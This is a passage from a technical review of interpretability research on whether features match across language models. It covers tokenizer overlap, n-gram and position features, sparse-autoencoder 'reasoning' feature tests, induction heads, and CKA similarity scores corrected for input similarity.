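| Llama-3.3 | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| GPT-4o | 74.9% | 77.1% | 40.3% | 29.0% | 58.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.0% | 70.2% | 47.8% | 25.1% | 55.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 65.5% | 66.9% | 26.5% | 10.0% | 46.1% |
| Falcon3 | 58.6% | 58.9% | 11.9% | 5.2% | 37.5% |

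The developer's name is a poor guide to whether two models have independent tokenizers. StableLM-2 comes from a British developer, but all 100,256 tokens that it shares with GPT-4's base vocabulary have the same ID numbers in both. Its lower agreement on running text may come from a different rule for numbers or punctuation, which matter little in a list of words. Llama-3.3 extends a vocabulary of the same type, so comparing it with StableLM-2 is close to comparing two models that share a tokenizer. GPT-4o comes from the same company as GPT-4 but agrees with it hardly more often than DeepSeek-V3 does.

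The low figures for passages exaggerate the differences between tokenizers, because a single word cut differently makes the whole passage count as different. Suppose a passage has 30 words and two tokenizers cut each word alike with probability p, independently of the other words. They then agree on the whole passage with probability p³⁰. For DeepSeek-V3's 47.8%, p would be about 98%, and for Falcon3's 11.9%, about 93%. These estimates are too high if the differences cluster in certain passages. Still, two tokenizers can cut most words alike even if they rarely agree on a whole passage, so many single-token features could match directly even between models with independent tokenizers.

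### Lining up activations

An activation correlation needs pairs of activations from the same piece of text. If the models have the same tokenizer, each token provides a pair. Otherwise, the researcher needs a larger unit that both models read as a whole number of tokens. Words usually work in languages that put spaces between them. A more general method is to cut the text wherever both tokenizers have a boundary and use the spans between cuts as units. The researcher then pools each feature's activations within a unit into one number, such as the mean, the maximum or the value at the last token.

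Suppose two models read "the traveller met a baker". The first model has feature A, and the second has features B and C.

| Word | Model 1's tokens | A | Model 2's tokens | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | the | 0 | the | 0 | 0 |
| traveller | travell + er | 0, 4 | trav + eller | 0, 4 | 4, 0 |
| met | met | 0 | met | 0 | 0 |
| a | a | 0 | a | 0 | 0 |
| baker | baker | 4 | bak + er | 0, 4 | 4, 0 |

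A and B fire when the model has read a complete word for a person. C fires on "trav" and "bak", before the model has seen how either word ends. The correlations across the five words depend on the method of pooling:

| Pooling | A with B | A with C |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Maximum | 1 | 1 |
| Last token | 1 | undefined, because C is always 0 |

With the mean, A has the values 0, 2, 0, 0, 4, while B and C both have 0, 2, 0, 0, 2. The mean understates the agreement between A and B only because "baker" is one token in the first model and two in the second. Both the mean and the maximum hide the difference between B and C. Using the last token's value reveals it, and at that point both models have read the same characters. But this method misses any feature that fires only at the beginning or in the middle of words.

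Pooling over whole sentences can hide much more. In each of ten models, Nayeem and Rafiei averaged the activation vectors of each sentence and compared these averages between sentences. In the middle layers, two sentences that differed only in one regional spelling had an average cosine similarity of 1.000, and unrelated sentences had 0.997. At the embedding layer, the figures were 0.902 and 0.504. Many of the sentences followed templates such as "The word is ...", so unrelated ones may have shared several words. The rise from 0.504 to 0.997 nevertheless suggests that all the middle-layer vectors share a large component. Researchers should subtract the average vector before they compare pooled activations by cosine.

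### What a different tokenizer leaves in common

Using a different tokenizer removes the shared vocabulary and token boundaries, at least where the two tokenizers split the text differently. The models still read the same words in the same order, with the same topics and frequencies. In the example, A and B could both be simple lookup features for "traveller" and "baker". Their correlation would then come from the words, just as a correlation between models with the same tokenizer can come from the tokens. The law of total covariance still applies with the current word in place of the current token, so a researcher can subtract each feature's average for the current word.

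Models with different tokenizers can also learn the same simple statistics of the text. Nayeem and Rafiei took pairs of sentences that differed only in an American or British spelling and kept the pairs in which a model's tokenizer split both sentences into the same number of tokens. They tested ten models from five families (Llama, StableLM, Ministral, Gemma and Falcon3). All ten predicted the British version less well in every pair, with an average extra loss of 0.19 to 0.42 per token. This is probably because American spellings are more common, making up 73–87% of occurrences in the six public text collections they examined. The ten models may not have been trained on these collections, but similar web text would give them the same preference. If two models with different tokenizers both have a feature for British spelling, word frequencies may be enough to explain it.

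### GPT-2 features with a counterpart in Gemma

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* reports that 24% of GPT-2 Small's single-token features (87 of 364) have a counterpart in Gemma, which uses a different tokenizer. The rate was 33% for proper nouns and 14% for function words. Two features counted as counterparts if the sentence embeddings of their automatically generated explanations had a cosine similarity above 0.7.

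This is weak evidence in either direction, because it doesn't test whether the features fire on the same text. Only 64% of the GPT-2 features' explanations contain the feature's own token, so the comparison can miss a real counterpart when an explanation is vague. Two vague explanations, such as "names of people", can also match even though the features fire on different names. Searching many Gemma features will produce some good matches by chance, so the 24% is hard to interpret without the match rate for features that should have no counterpart.

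Two of the paper's results raise further doubts. The three matched function words have an average similarity of 0.68, which is impossible if every match exceeds 0.7. The paper also reports that the matched features share no surface forms, which is surprising for two models that read English. The two tokenizers mark the space before a word with different symbols, so comparing raw tokens could miss identical words.

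A better measurement would line up the features' activations on the same words.

### Noise in words and in characters

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, avoided the problem of alignment by comparing what models output. They tested nine sentence-embedding models, which turn a sentence into a single vector. A model's score was how well the similarity of two vectors tracked human ratings of how similar the sentences were. Tao and colleagues then damaged the sentences, either by deleting each word with probability ε or by replacing each character with a random one with probability ε. For these models, the share of the original score that remained was roughly

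$$e^{-k\varepsilon}$$

where a larger k means that the score falls faster. The second row of the table gives the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation across models divided by their mean, averaged over noise levels.

| | Word deletion | Character replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Decay rate k | 1.41–1.57 | 5.68–8.70 |
| Variation between the nine models | 2.2% | 14.2% |

The models degraded almost identically when words were deleted from their input, but differently when characters were altered. Tao and colleagues attribute this to tokenization. Deleting a word removes its tokens and leaves the others mostly intact. A wrong character makes the tokenizer re-split the whole word, often into several unrelated pieces that depend on the vocabulary. At a noise level of 0.1, one character replacement changed 2.7–3.7 tokens, while one word deletion changed 1.0–1.7.

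Variation under character noise was lower among models with the same tokenizer, at 5.6% in the MiniLM group and 8.6% in the BERT group. Models that share a tokenizer often share a design and a developer too, so the tokenizer may not explain the whole reduction.

Two further tests keep more conditions fixed. In the first, Tao and colleagues gave a character-level model and three ordinary models the same additional training. With 10% of characters replaced, the character-level model kept 70% of its score and the others kept 49–55%, while all four kept 85–90% under word deletion. In the second, they replaced the same share of characters but grouped the errors into longer blocks. As the blocks grew from 1 to 12 characters, the number of changed tokens fell by half and the variation between the nine models fell from 14.3% to 5.6%. But longer blocks also damage fewer words, so the test doesn't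 fully isolate the tokenizer. Tao and colleagues treat the number of changed tokens as only part of the cause. When character and word edits changed the same number of tokens, word edits still moved the sentence vector about three times as far.

Tao and colleagues also took eight models with different kinds of pretraining, whose decay rates under word deletion ranged from 2.1 to 9.7. After all eight had the same short training to give related sentences similar vectors, their rates were between 1.41 and 1.57. Under character noise, the variation between models fell only from 29.7% to 13.0%. The agreement under word noise therefore depends on a common training objective as well as common input.

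Across 18 models that generate text, the effect of noise on their next-token predictions varied by 2.0% for words and 4.8% for characters, but the geometry of their middle layers differed widely between model families. Similar responses to noise are therefore weak evidence that two models have matching features.

### Models of different languages

Comparing models trained on different languages can also remove most of the shared words. Zhou and Salhan (2025), in *Extended Abstract for "Linguistic Universals"*, propose to study models trained on one language each, with the same architecture and training budget. They plan to train SAEs on the models' activations and match features across languages by how strongly their activations correlate. The abstract gives no results.

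Activation correlation needs paired inputs, and for models trained on different languages the natural choice is a text and its translation. Because word order differs, activations would have to be compared across whole sentences, or across words aligned by a separate procedure. Translations preserve topics, numbers, many names, much of the punctuation and, roughly, sentence length, so a feature for dates could match across two languages for that reason alone. A match between features that track a sentence's grammatical subject would be stronger evidence of a shared linguistic principle, if it held among sentences of similar length and topic.

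## Features of short token sequences and of position

Subtracting each feature's average for the current token removes the simplest kind of agreement between two models, but leaves agreement that comes from the preceding tokens or from the position in the text. A model needs little computation to represent either.

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens, such as the bigram "Barack Obama". An n-gram feature fires on the last token of a particular n-gram. A token-in-context feature fires on one token, but only in a certain kind of text. A position feature fires at certain distances from the start of the text, regardless of which tokens are there.

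Bricken and colleagues found token-in-context and n-gram features in their one-layer model. Separate features fire on "the" in different kinds of text, such as mathematics, and another feature predicts the "19" in "COVID-19".

### How one layer can build them

Suppose the tokenizer splits the name into "COVID", "-" and "19". To predict "19", the model has to recognise at the hyphen that the previous token was "COVID". An attention head that always looks one position back can supply this information. If we ignore the other heads, the residual stream at position t is then

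$$\mathbf{r}_t=\mathbf{e}(x_t)+V\,\mathbf{e}(x_{t-1})$$

where e(x) is the embedding of token x and the matrix V determines what the head copies. An MLP neuron can now respond to the pair. Its weights w need an inner product of 1 with e("-"), 1 with V e("COVID") and about 0 with the vectors of all other tokens. With a threshold of 1.5, its activation is ReLU(w·r − 1.5):

| Previous token | Current token | w·r | Activation |
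|---|---|---|---|
| COVID | - | 2 | 0.5 |
| COVID | patients | 1 | 0 |
| well | - | 1 | 0 |
| well | known | 0 | 0 |

The neuron fires only if both conditions hold, and its output can raise the logit of "19".

Detecting "the" in mathematical text requires an attention head that averages over many earlier tokens instead of picking out one. If words such as "theorem" and "integer" make up enough of the average, a neuron of the same design fires on "the" only in such text. Word order doesn't matter, so a count of mathematical words would work just as well.

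An SAE can also combine the two conditions itself. Bricken and colleagues' encoder computes feature activations as

$$f_i(\mathbf{x})=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)_i$$

where W_e is a table of weights and b_d and b_e are constant vectors. This is the same form as the neuron above. An SAE on the residual stream can therefore learn a feature for "COVID" followed by a hyphen even if no neuron in the model detects that pair. Two models with matching bigram features may share nothing more than a head that looks one token back. The objection is weaker for Bricken and colleagues' own features, because they trained their SAEs on MLP activations, where the model's neurons have already combined the tokens.

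### Neurons that track position

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, noticed neurons that never fired except on the first few tokens, across diverse kinds of text. This led them to search for neurons whose firing depends on position. They measured the dependence by mutual information:

$$I(\mathrm{act};\mathrm{pos})=H(\mathrm{act})-H(\mathrm{act}\mid\mathrm{pos})$$

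Here "act" records whether the neuron is active, "pos" is the token's position, and H is entropy. The study used texts of 2,048 tokens from Wikipedia, mathematics problems and code, and selected neurons with mutual information above 0.05.

If the unit is bits, a neuron that fires on 63% of tokens in the first half of each text and 37% in the second half is almost exactly at this threshold. A neuron that always fires on the first five tokens and never afterwards scores only 0.025, because it fires on so few tokens. The threshold is therefore better at finding neurons that depend broadly on position than neurons that fire only at the first few positions, the kind that prompted the search.

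If two models each have such a first-five-tokens neuron, the two neurons' activations will have a correlation of 1. Subtracting each neuron's average activation for the current token hardly changes this, because texts begin with many different tokens. An input-only baseline has to include position to remove the correlation.

Voita and colleagues also found that larger models have more neurons specialised for particular n-grams, and that this difference is greater for longer n-grams. Larger models may therefore offer more opportunities for trivial matches, even though they can also perform more complex computations.

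### How well n-grams describe predictions

Work from 2024 tested how much of a language model's behaviour such simple statistics can describe. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, compared a model's predictions with rules that count sequences in its training data. Each rule takes up to seven tokens of context and does one of three things with each token: keep it, drop it or replace it with a wildcard that matches anything. If α is the resulting pattern, the rule predicts the next token t with probability

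$$R_\alpha(t)=\frac{\#\{\alpha t\}}{\#\{\alpha *\}}$$

where # counts occurrences in the training data and the asterisk stands for any token. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what follows that exact phrase, while another counts what follows "the", any token and "dog".

For every prediction, Nguyen chose the rule that came closest to the model's probabilities and checked whether the rule and the model had the same most likely token. For comparison, he used a single back-off rule, which always takes the longest recent sequence that occurs in the training data. The model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, had 160 million parameters, and the model trained on Wikipedia had 1.4 billion.

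| Maximum context | Best rule, TinyStories | Back-off, TinyStories | Best rule, Wikipedia | Back-off, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 30.0% | 30.0% | 24.3% | 24.3% |
| 3 tokens | 54.3% | 48.7% | 48.8% | 42.9% |
| 5 tokens | 68.8% | 54.6% | 58.5% | 43.7% |
| 7 tokens | 78.0% | 56.7% | 65.0% | 43.9% |

With another measure of closeness, the best-rule results for seven tokens rise to 79% and 68%, the figures in the paper's abstract. But Nguyen chose these rules from several hundred after seeing the model's answer, and he calls the result a description rather than an explanation. The back-off rule is therefore the fairer test of what a fixed table can predict.

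Agreement on the most likely token also hides differences in the rest of the distribution. Nguyen's main measure of distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is the share of probability that would have to move to make two distributions equal. At seven tokens of context, the distance on TinyStories was 0.27 for the best rule and 0.47 for back-off, which uses a fixed table. On Wikipedia, the distances were 0.39 and 0.60.

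Nguyen's comparison of separate training runs is more directly relevant to universality. He trained five models on the same stories in different orders and tested them on about 6,000 seven-token contexts. When the models made similar predictions, an n-gram rule usually came close to those predictions, even if the context was rare in the training data.

The converse follows from the triangle inequality. If the predictions p and q of two models are each within a distance δ of the same rule r, then

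$$d(p,q)\le d(p,r)+d(r,q)\le 2\delta$$

Two models that both fit the n-gram counts well must agree. Nguyen found that agreement without a good n-gram rule is uncommon on these short contexts. This result concerns outputs, not internal features, but it means that the inputs on which models agree most are poor places to look for evidence of shared deeper computation.

A transformer is still not equivalent to an n-gram table. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) reports that transformers learn n-gram models with arbitrary probabilities less well than counting-based methods do, although transformers can in principle represent any such model. Nguyen notes that writing a rhyming poem about mathematics requires much more than his rules.

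### Simple statistics early in training

Models also learn these statistics in a similar order. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) showed that image classifiers first rely on the mean and covariance of their inputs and only later use more complex statistics. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to text.

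The link between images and text is that n-gram frequencies are a kind of average product, like the covariances between pixels that shape first-layer filters. If each token is a list of zeros with a single 1 at its vocabulary index, then for tokens a and b in neighbouring positions

$$E\big[\mathbf{1}(x_1=a)\,\mathbf{1}(x_2=b)\big]=P(x_1=a,\,x_2=b)$$

The product of the two entries is 1 only when both tokens are present, so its average is the frequency of the bigram. Belrose and colleagues prove that, more generally, products of up to k entries correspond to n-grams of up to k tokens.

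They then generated artificial text from frequency tables and measured how well Pythia models predicted it at different points in training. In unigram text, each token is drawn at random according to its overall frequency, while in bigram text the probabilities depend on the previous token. The models got better at predicting both kinds until somewhere between steps 64 and 256, peaking first on unigram text. They then got worse until about step 1,000, as they came to rely on longer contexts, which are meaningless in such text.

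The random seed had very little effect on these curves, with up to ten training runs available for some model sizes. Two models at the same early step therefore probably resemble each other because both have learned token and bigram frequencies. Similarity at the end of training is more likely to reflect something else, though these curves don't show that it does.

### The token-injection test

A feature's label can make it seem more abstract than it is. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined SAE features that seem to detect reasoning because they fire more strongly on worked-out solutions than on ordinary web text. Such solutions also contain more words like "wait" and "let", so a feature for these words would also fire more strongly on them.

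For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, Ma and colleagues took the 100 features that differed most between the two kinds of text. They found the tokens on which each feature fired most strongly and inserted three of them into 64-token passages of web text. In other versions, they inserted two bigrams, one trigram, or tokens along with their usual preceding context. They measured the rise in activation with Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the pooled standard deviation, and kept the largest effect for each feature.

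In the 14 main combinations, 45% to 90% of features responded to the inserted tokens. This count includes weak responses, with an effect size (d) as low as 0.2. At that size, the two distributions overlap by about 92% if they are normal with equal spread. Effects were smaller in the older Gemma 2 models, where the average d was below 0.3.

A separate measurement asks how much of a feature's total activation falls on the 30 tokens that activate it most. Between 30% and 78% of the top features had more than half of their activation on these tokens. The two measures can differ widely for the same 100 features:

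| Model and layer | Reasoning dataset | Respond to inserted tokens | Over half of activation on 30 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 17 | s1K (mathematics) | 90% | 32% |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | s1K (mathematics) | 45% | 30% |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 27 | General Inquiry | 64% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, layer 19 | General Inquiry | 59% | 69% |

Token-in-context features can explain part of the discrepancy. Like token entropy, the 30-token measure ignores context, so it counts a feature for "the" in mathematics as token-dependent, even though inserting "the" into a news report wouldn't activate it. Conversely, a feature that fires on any of a hundred discourse words spreads its activation over many tokens, but three of those words may be enough to activate it. Neither measure alone gives the share of features that are trivial.

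The injected tokens also reproduced only part of the response to real reasoning text. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, they raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on mathematical solutions. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on the solutions. The means therefore seem to be close largely because of some very strong activations. A control with randomly chosen tokens would help show how much of the rise depends on the particular words.

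Ma and colleagues then tested 248 features that had not responded to injection, taken from the main combinations. The language model Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each feature detected, wrote text containing no reasoning to try to trigger it, and paraphrased real reasoning to try to stop it from activating. None of the 248 met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases that announce a plan or to a formal academic style.

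The criteria are strict, because a genuine feature has to survive repeated attempts to find exceptions. As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, a model could also spread information about reasoning over many features, or mix it with verbal cues in one feature. The results are evidence against labelling individual features "reasoning", but they don't show that the models lack shared reasoning mechanisms.

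### Why sparse autoencoders favour verbal cues

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why an SAE might keep the cue and lose the reasoning. They model an activation as a fixed cue plus a part that varies from one piece of reasoning to another:

$$\mathbf{h}=a\,\mathbf{v}_1+b\,\mathbf{g}$$

The cue has strength a in the direction v₁, while g spreads the varying part evenly over k − 1 other directions. Even if the dictionary contains all these directions, a penalty of λ on the sum of the absolute feature values shrinks each value by λ/2 and sets values smaller than λ/2 to zero.

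Suppose a and b are both 1, there are 100 varying directions and λ is 0.4. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared length. The varying part has a typical size of 0.1 in each direction, so most of its values fall below the cut-off of 0.2, and only about 1% of its squared length remains. Both parts are equally strong in the model, but the SAE's features describe almost nothing except the cue.

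This account is idealised, since real reasoning need not spread evenly over perpendicular directions. If it is roughly right, though, SAEs trained on two models will both favour the verbal cues in the text, and their "reasoning" features will correlate because both models read the same cues.

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this bias by training SAEs on activations of Qwen3.5-9B averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. They counted a feature as representing a high-level concept if at least six of its ten strong examples shared a concept that no simple surface rule could identify. In a sample of 1,000 features per SAE, 34.8% passed this test, compared with 17.2% for an ordinary SAE.

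They also removed the cue words from passages in which a writer abandons one approach and tries another. The chunk-based SAE still detected 66% of these passages, while the token-level ones detected fewer than 5%. Token-level training is therefore part of the reason abstract features are scarce in these dictionaries. However, a chunk average still reflects the passage's vocabulary, so two chunk-level features could match because they share a topic.

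### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that copies whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If a story introduces a character called "Barack Quill", the head raises the logit of "Quill" when "Barack" appears again, even though "Obama" is far more common after "Barack" in general.

Elhage and colleagues described how two layers of attention can do this. A head in the first layer copies the identity of the previous token into the current position, so the position of "Quill" also records that "Barack" came before it. At the second "Barack", a head in the next layer attends to the earlier position with that record and copies "Quill" to the output.

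A fixed n-gram table can't replace an induction head. A bigram table makes the same prediction after every "Barack", and a longer table fails once the earlier mention lies outside its window. An induction head predicts different continuations in different texts, even when the last few tokens are identical. If the predictions of induction heads in two models vary in the same way, their agreement remains after a baseline removes everything the last few tokens can predict.

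Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that induction heads form in transformers of many sizes. Finding induction heads in different models is stronger evidence of shared computation than finding the same bigram feature, because each model has to combine two heads in different layers. Finding only the head that looks one token back would not be enough, since a bigram detector also needs that head.

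Repetition is the simple input statistic that can imitate an induction head. Words that have occurred in a text are likely to occur again, whatever their order. A common test uses a sequence of random tokens followed by an exact copy. If the sequence contains 50 different tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, a model that guesses evenly over the whole vocabulary has a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8. A model that guesses evenly among the 50 tokens it has already seen has a loss of ln 50, or about 3.9, on the copy. The second model achieves almost two thirds of the possible improvement without learning which token follows which.

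Better predictions later in a text are also not enough to show that a model is copying. Belrose and colleagues found that Pythia-12B eventually improved over the course of each artificial bigram text, and attributed this to learning from the context. But once the bigram table is known, earlier occurrences of a token in such text add no information about what comes next. The model could improve by detecting that only the last token matters and then using frequencies it had already stored.

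Activation correlation has the same weakness, because a feature that fires on any repeated token will be active in many of the same places as an induction head. Changing the token after the earlier occurrence can distinguish the two. If the story introduces "Barack Stone" instead of "Barack Quill", the repeated-token feature still responds the same way to the second "Barack", but an induction head now predicts "Stone".

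## Layer similarity scores and the input similarity they inherit

Activation correlation compares one feature with another. To compare two whole layers, researchers usually compute a single score based only on which inputs produce similar activations in each layer. Two networks given the same inputs start from the same similarities between those inputs, which can raise the score whatever the networks compute.

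### From activations to one score

Take n inputs and let **x**_i be the layer's activation vector for input i, after subtracting each neuron's mean over all the inputs. The representational similarity matrix (RSM) contains the inner product of every pair:

$$K_{ij}=\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_j$$

Entry (i, j) is large if the layer responds similarly to inputs i and j. The matrix has one row and one column per input, however many neurons the layer has, so the RSMs of two networks have the same shape.

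Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) is the cosine between two RSMs, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(K_1,K_2)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{1,ij}\,K_{2,ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{1,ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{2,ij}^2}}$$

It is 1 if the two matrices are proportional, and it can't be negative.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience and has several versions. A common one starts from the distance between each pair of inputs, D_ij = ‖**x**_i − **x**_j‖, and computes the rank correlation of these distances across the two networks:

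$$\mathrm{RSA}=\rho_{\text{rank}}\big(\{D_{1,ij}\},\{D_{2,ij}\}\big),\qquad i<j$$

With 20 images, for example, there are 190 pairs to rank.

Rotating a layer's activations, or multiplying them all by the same number, changes neither score, but stretching them in one direction changes both. Researchers disagree about whether a measure should ignore stretching too. According to Klabunde and colleagues, one argument for ignoring it is that the next layer could undo any invertible linear map. An argument against is that such a measure would treat all full-rank representations as equivalent if a layer has more neurons than there are inputs.

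### How wide a random layer has to be

Because wide random layers nearly preserve the inner products between inputs, two of them have a CKA close to 1. How close depends on the inputs as well as the width. For two linear layers with D neurons each and independent Gaussian weights, working out the expected value of each sum in the CKA formula gives approximately

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{1}{1+(d+1)/D},\qquad d=\frac{\big(\sum_i K^0_{ii}\big)^2}{\sum_{i,j}(K^0_{ij})^2}$$

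where K⁰ is the RSM of the inputs themselves. The number d is their effective dimension. It is 10 if the inputs vary equally in ten directions and not at all in any other, and close to 1 if one direction dominates.

Photographs vary mostly in a few coarse patterns, so their effective dimension is low. If that dimension is 10 and each layer has 1,000 neurons, two random layers have a CKA score of 0.99. Token identities can have a much higher effective dimension. Two random embedding tables with 1,000 dimensions and 1,000 equally common tokens score only about 0.5. Yet an SAE could find single-token features in both tables that fire at exactly the same places. Real text has a lower effective dimension than this example because a few common tokens make up much of it, but a shared vocabulary can still affect feature matching and CKA to very different degrees.

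### Subtracting the input's similarity

In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) treat the similarity between inputs as a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate. They demonstrated this confounding on the first layer of ResNet18 with 20 images from CIFAR10, using two pairs of networks. The first pair was a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet and a copy that they trained further on CIFAR10. They made the second pair by adding different Gaussian noise, with variance 1, to every parameter of two copies of the pretrained network.

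| Pair of networks | CKA | Corrected CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Two noise-corrupted copies | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Pretrained and fine-tuned | 0.95 | 0.72 |

Cui and colleagues call the noise-corrupted networks random, but they still contain the same trained weights, with noise added. This probably matters little. If the trained weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, for instance, the weights of the two copies correlate at only 0.01/1.01, or about 0.01. The similarity score of 0.99 therefore can't come from what the pretrained network learned.

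The correction is a regression. Cui and colleagues assume that each network's RSM is a multiple of the input's RSM plus a remainder. They estimate the multiple by least squares and subtract it:

$$dK=K-\hat\alpha K^0,\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K^0_{ij}K_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(K^0_{ij})^2}$$

They do this separately for each network and then compare the two remainders.

In a small example with four pairs of inputs, each network's similarity for a pair is the sum of a part that both networks inherit from the input and a part specific to that network.

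| Pair of inputs | Shared part | Private to A | Private to B | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| 4 | −2 | −1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

The columns for A and B each have a mean of 0. Their products sum to 9 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 16, and the squares in each column sum to 20, so the correlation is 16/20 = 0.8. If the researcher measures the input similarity as (2, 2, −2, −2), the estimated multiple is 16/16 = 1 for both networks. Subtracting the input similarity from each column leaves the private parts. Their products sum to 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, so the corrected correlation is 0.

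For CKA, Cui and colleagues also set any negative eigenvalues of the remainders to zero before they compute the score, because a real RSM has none. This changes what the corrected score means, because two matrices without negative eigenvalues can't have a negative CKA, and unrelated ones will usually have a positive one. If the remainders were large matrices of independent Gaussian noise, the expected score after this step would be 32/(9π²), or about 0.36. Real remainders have more structure, so 0.36 is only a rough guide, but it suggests that much of the 0.43 between the noisy networks may come from the procedure. The gap between 0.43 and 0.72 is therefore more informative than either score alone.

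### Telling trained pairs from random ones

In a larger test, Cui and colleagues trained 50 ResNet18 networks on CIFAR10 from different random starts. They compared each with the network pretrained on ImageNet, in each of ResNet18's eight blocks of two or three convolutional layers. They counted a trained pair as detected if its score exceeded the upper end of the 95% range for pairs of random networks. They made the random networks either by adding very large noise to the pretrained weights or by shuffling the weights within each layer. The table shows the share of the 50 trained pairs detected with each score.

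| Block | CKA, noise | Corrected CKA, noise | CKA, shuffled | Corrected CKA, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 7 and 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These figures come from the preprint. The published version describes the noisy networks as random initializations instead, but reports the same averages over the eight blocks (24% for CKA and 50% for corrected CKA).

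The correction clearly helps in blocks 3 and 4, though how much depends on the kind of random network. When the random networks were made by shuffling the trained weights, which preserves their sizes, ordinary CKA already detected every pair in block 3. RSA did worse throughout. After correction, it detected every pair in the first two blocks and almost none in later blocks.

The corrected score can separate trained networks from random ones in the early blocks, but this doesn't show that the trained networks share deeper computation. Cui and colleagues expected the ImageNet and CIFAR10 networks to match in these blocks because both learn low-level features from similar photographs. However, some of that agreement arises even with random labels, as Chowers and Weiss found for first layers. Subtracting the similarity between raw images doesn't remove it.

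In the last four blocks, the correction fails almost completely. Cui and colleagues suggest that networks trained on ImageNet and CIFAR10 differ at a high level because the datasets contain different classes. That may be true, but they also report that in the last three blocks the trained pairs scored much lower than the random pairs, even after correction. So the correction left much of the random networks' similarity in place.

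The assumption of a linear effect is a likely reason. Two infinitely wide random ReLU networks of the same design would have identical RSMs. Subtracting the same multiple of K⁰ from both would leave identical remainders, so the corrected score would still be 1. The remainders would be zero only if the similarities after a layer were exactly proportional to those before it, but the ReLU makes the relationship slightly more curved at every layer. The correction therefore lowers the score of two random networks only if they are narrow enough for chance differences between them to outweigh this shared curvature.

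Cui and colleagues tested the assumption that the relationship is linear by adding squares and higher powers of the input similarity to the regression. The fit improved slightly in the deepest layers and hardly at all elsewhere. But they ran this check on a trained network, not on the random ones.

They also tried subtracting a multiple of the previous block's RSM instead of the input's. This raised detection in block 5 from 4% to 78% against shuffled networks, but lowered detection in block 4 from 100% to 42% against noisy ones. They point out that this subtraction also discards everything that earlier layers computed.

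### Comparisons across datasets and languages

The correction makes the largest relative difference when the scores come from different datasets. Cui and colleagues made six versions of a pretrained network by adding increasing amounts of noise to it, then tested whether each version scored as significantly more similar to the original than the next noisier one. With images from 19 differently corrupted copies of CIFAR10, this held in 18% of cases for CKA and 29% for corrected CKA. With different samples from the same dataset, the figures were 65% and 80%.

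When researchers compare networks on a single dataset, K⁰ is the same for every pair. Cui and colleagues expect CKA and corrected CKA to lead to similar conclusions in that case, and both matched corresponding layers across five networks with different random starts. Studies of universality also usually use a single dataset, so their rankings of model pairs may well stay the same after the correction. But the input raises every pair's score, which affects any claim that two models are 90% similar.

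The experiment with text used XLM-RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on 100 languages, with more text in English than in any other. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies in English, Spanish, Polish and Russian to rate how similar two sentences are. They then compared each copy with the original, using sentences in the copy's language. To rank the languages by similarity to English, they trained a classifier to tell English sentences from those in the other language, and took more mistakes to mean greater similarity.

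Cui and colleagues expected the copies fine-tuned in languages less like English to have changed more. CKA's ranking of the languages ran slightly against this expectation, with a rank correlation of −0.23, while corrected CKA's ranking agreed with it, with a rank correlation of 0.72. In a similar test on four styles of image, from photographs to quick drawings, the correction raised the correlation from 0.68 to 0.75. The improvement on text is large, but each ranking has only four languages. The standard errors, below 0.02, reflect variation across ten repetitions of the training, but not the choice of languages.

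A corrected score for text is also hard to interpret without knowing what input similarity the correction removed. For images, K⁰ comes from the pixels. A sentence has no equally obvious vector, and Cui and colleagues don't say what they used in either the preprint or the main text of the published paper. One option is to count how often each token occurs, but then "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" are identical, and "cat" and "Cat" may have nothing in common. Another is to average the model's own token embeddings. That would make "cat" and "Cat" similar, but the model learned this similarity from co-occurrence, so the correction would remove similarity due to simple statistics as well as similarity in the raw input.

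### Errors in both directions

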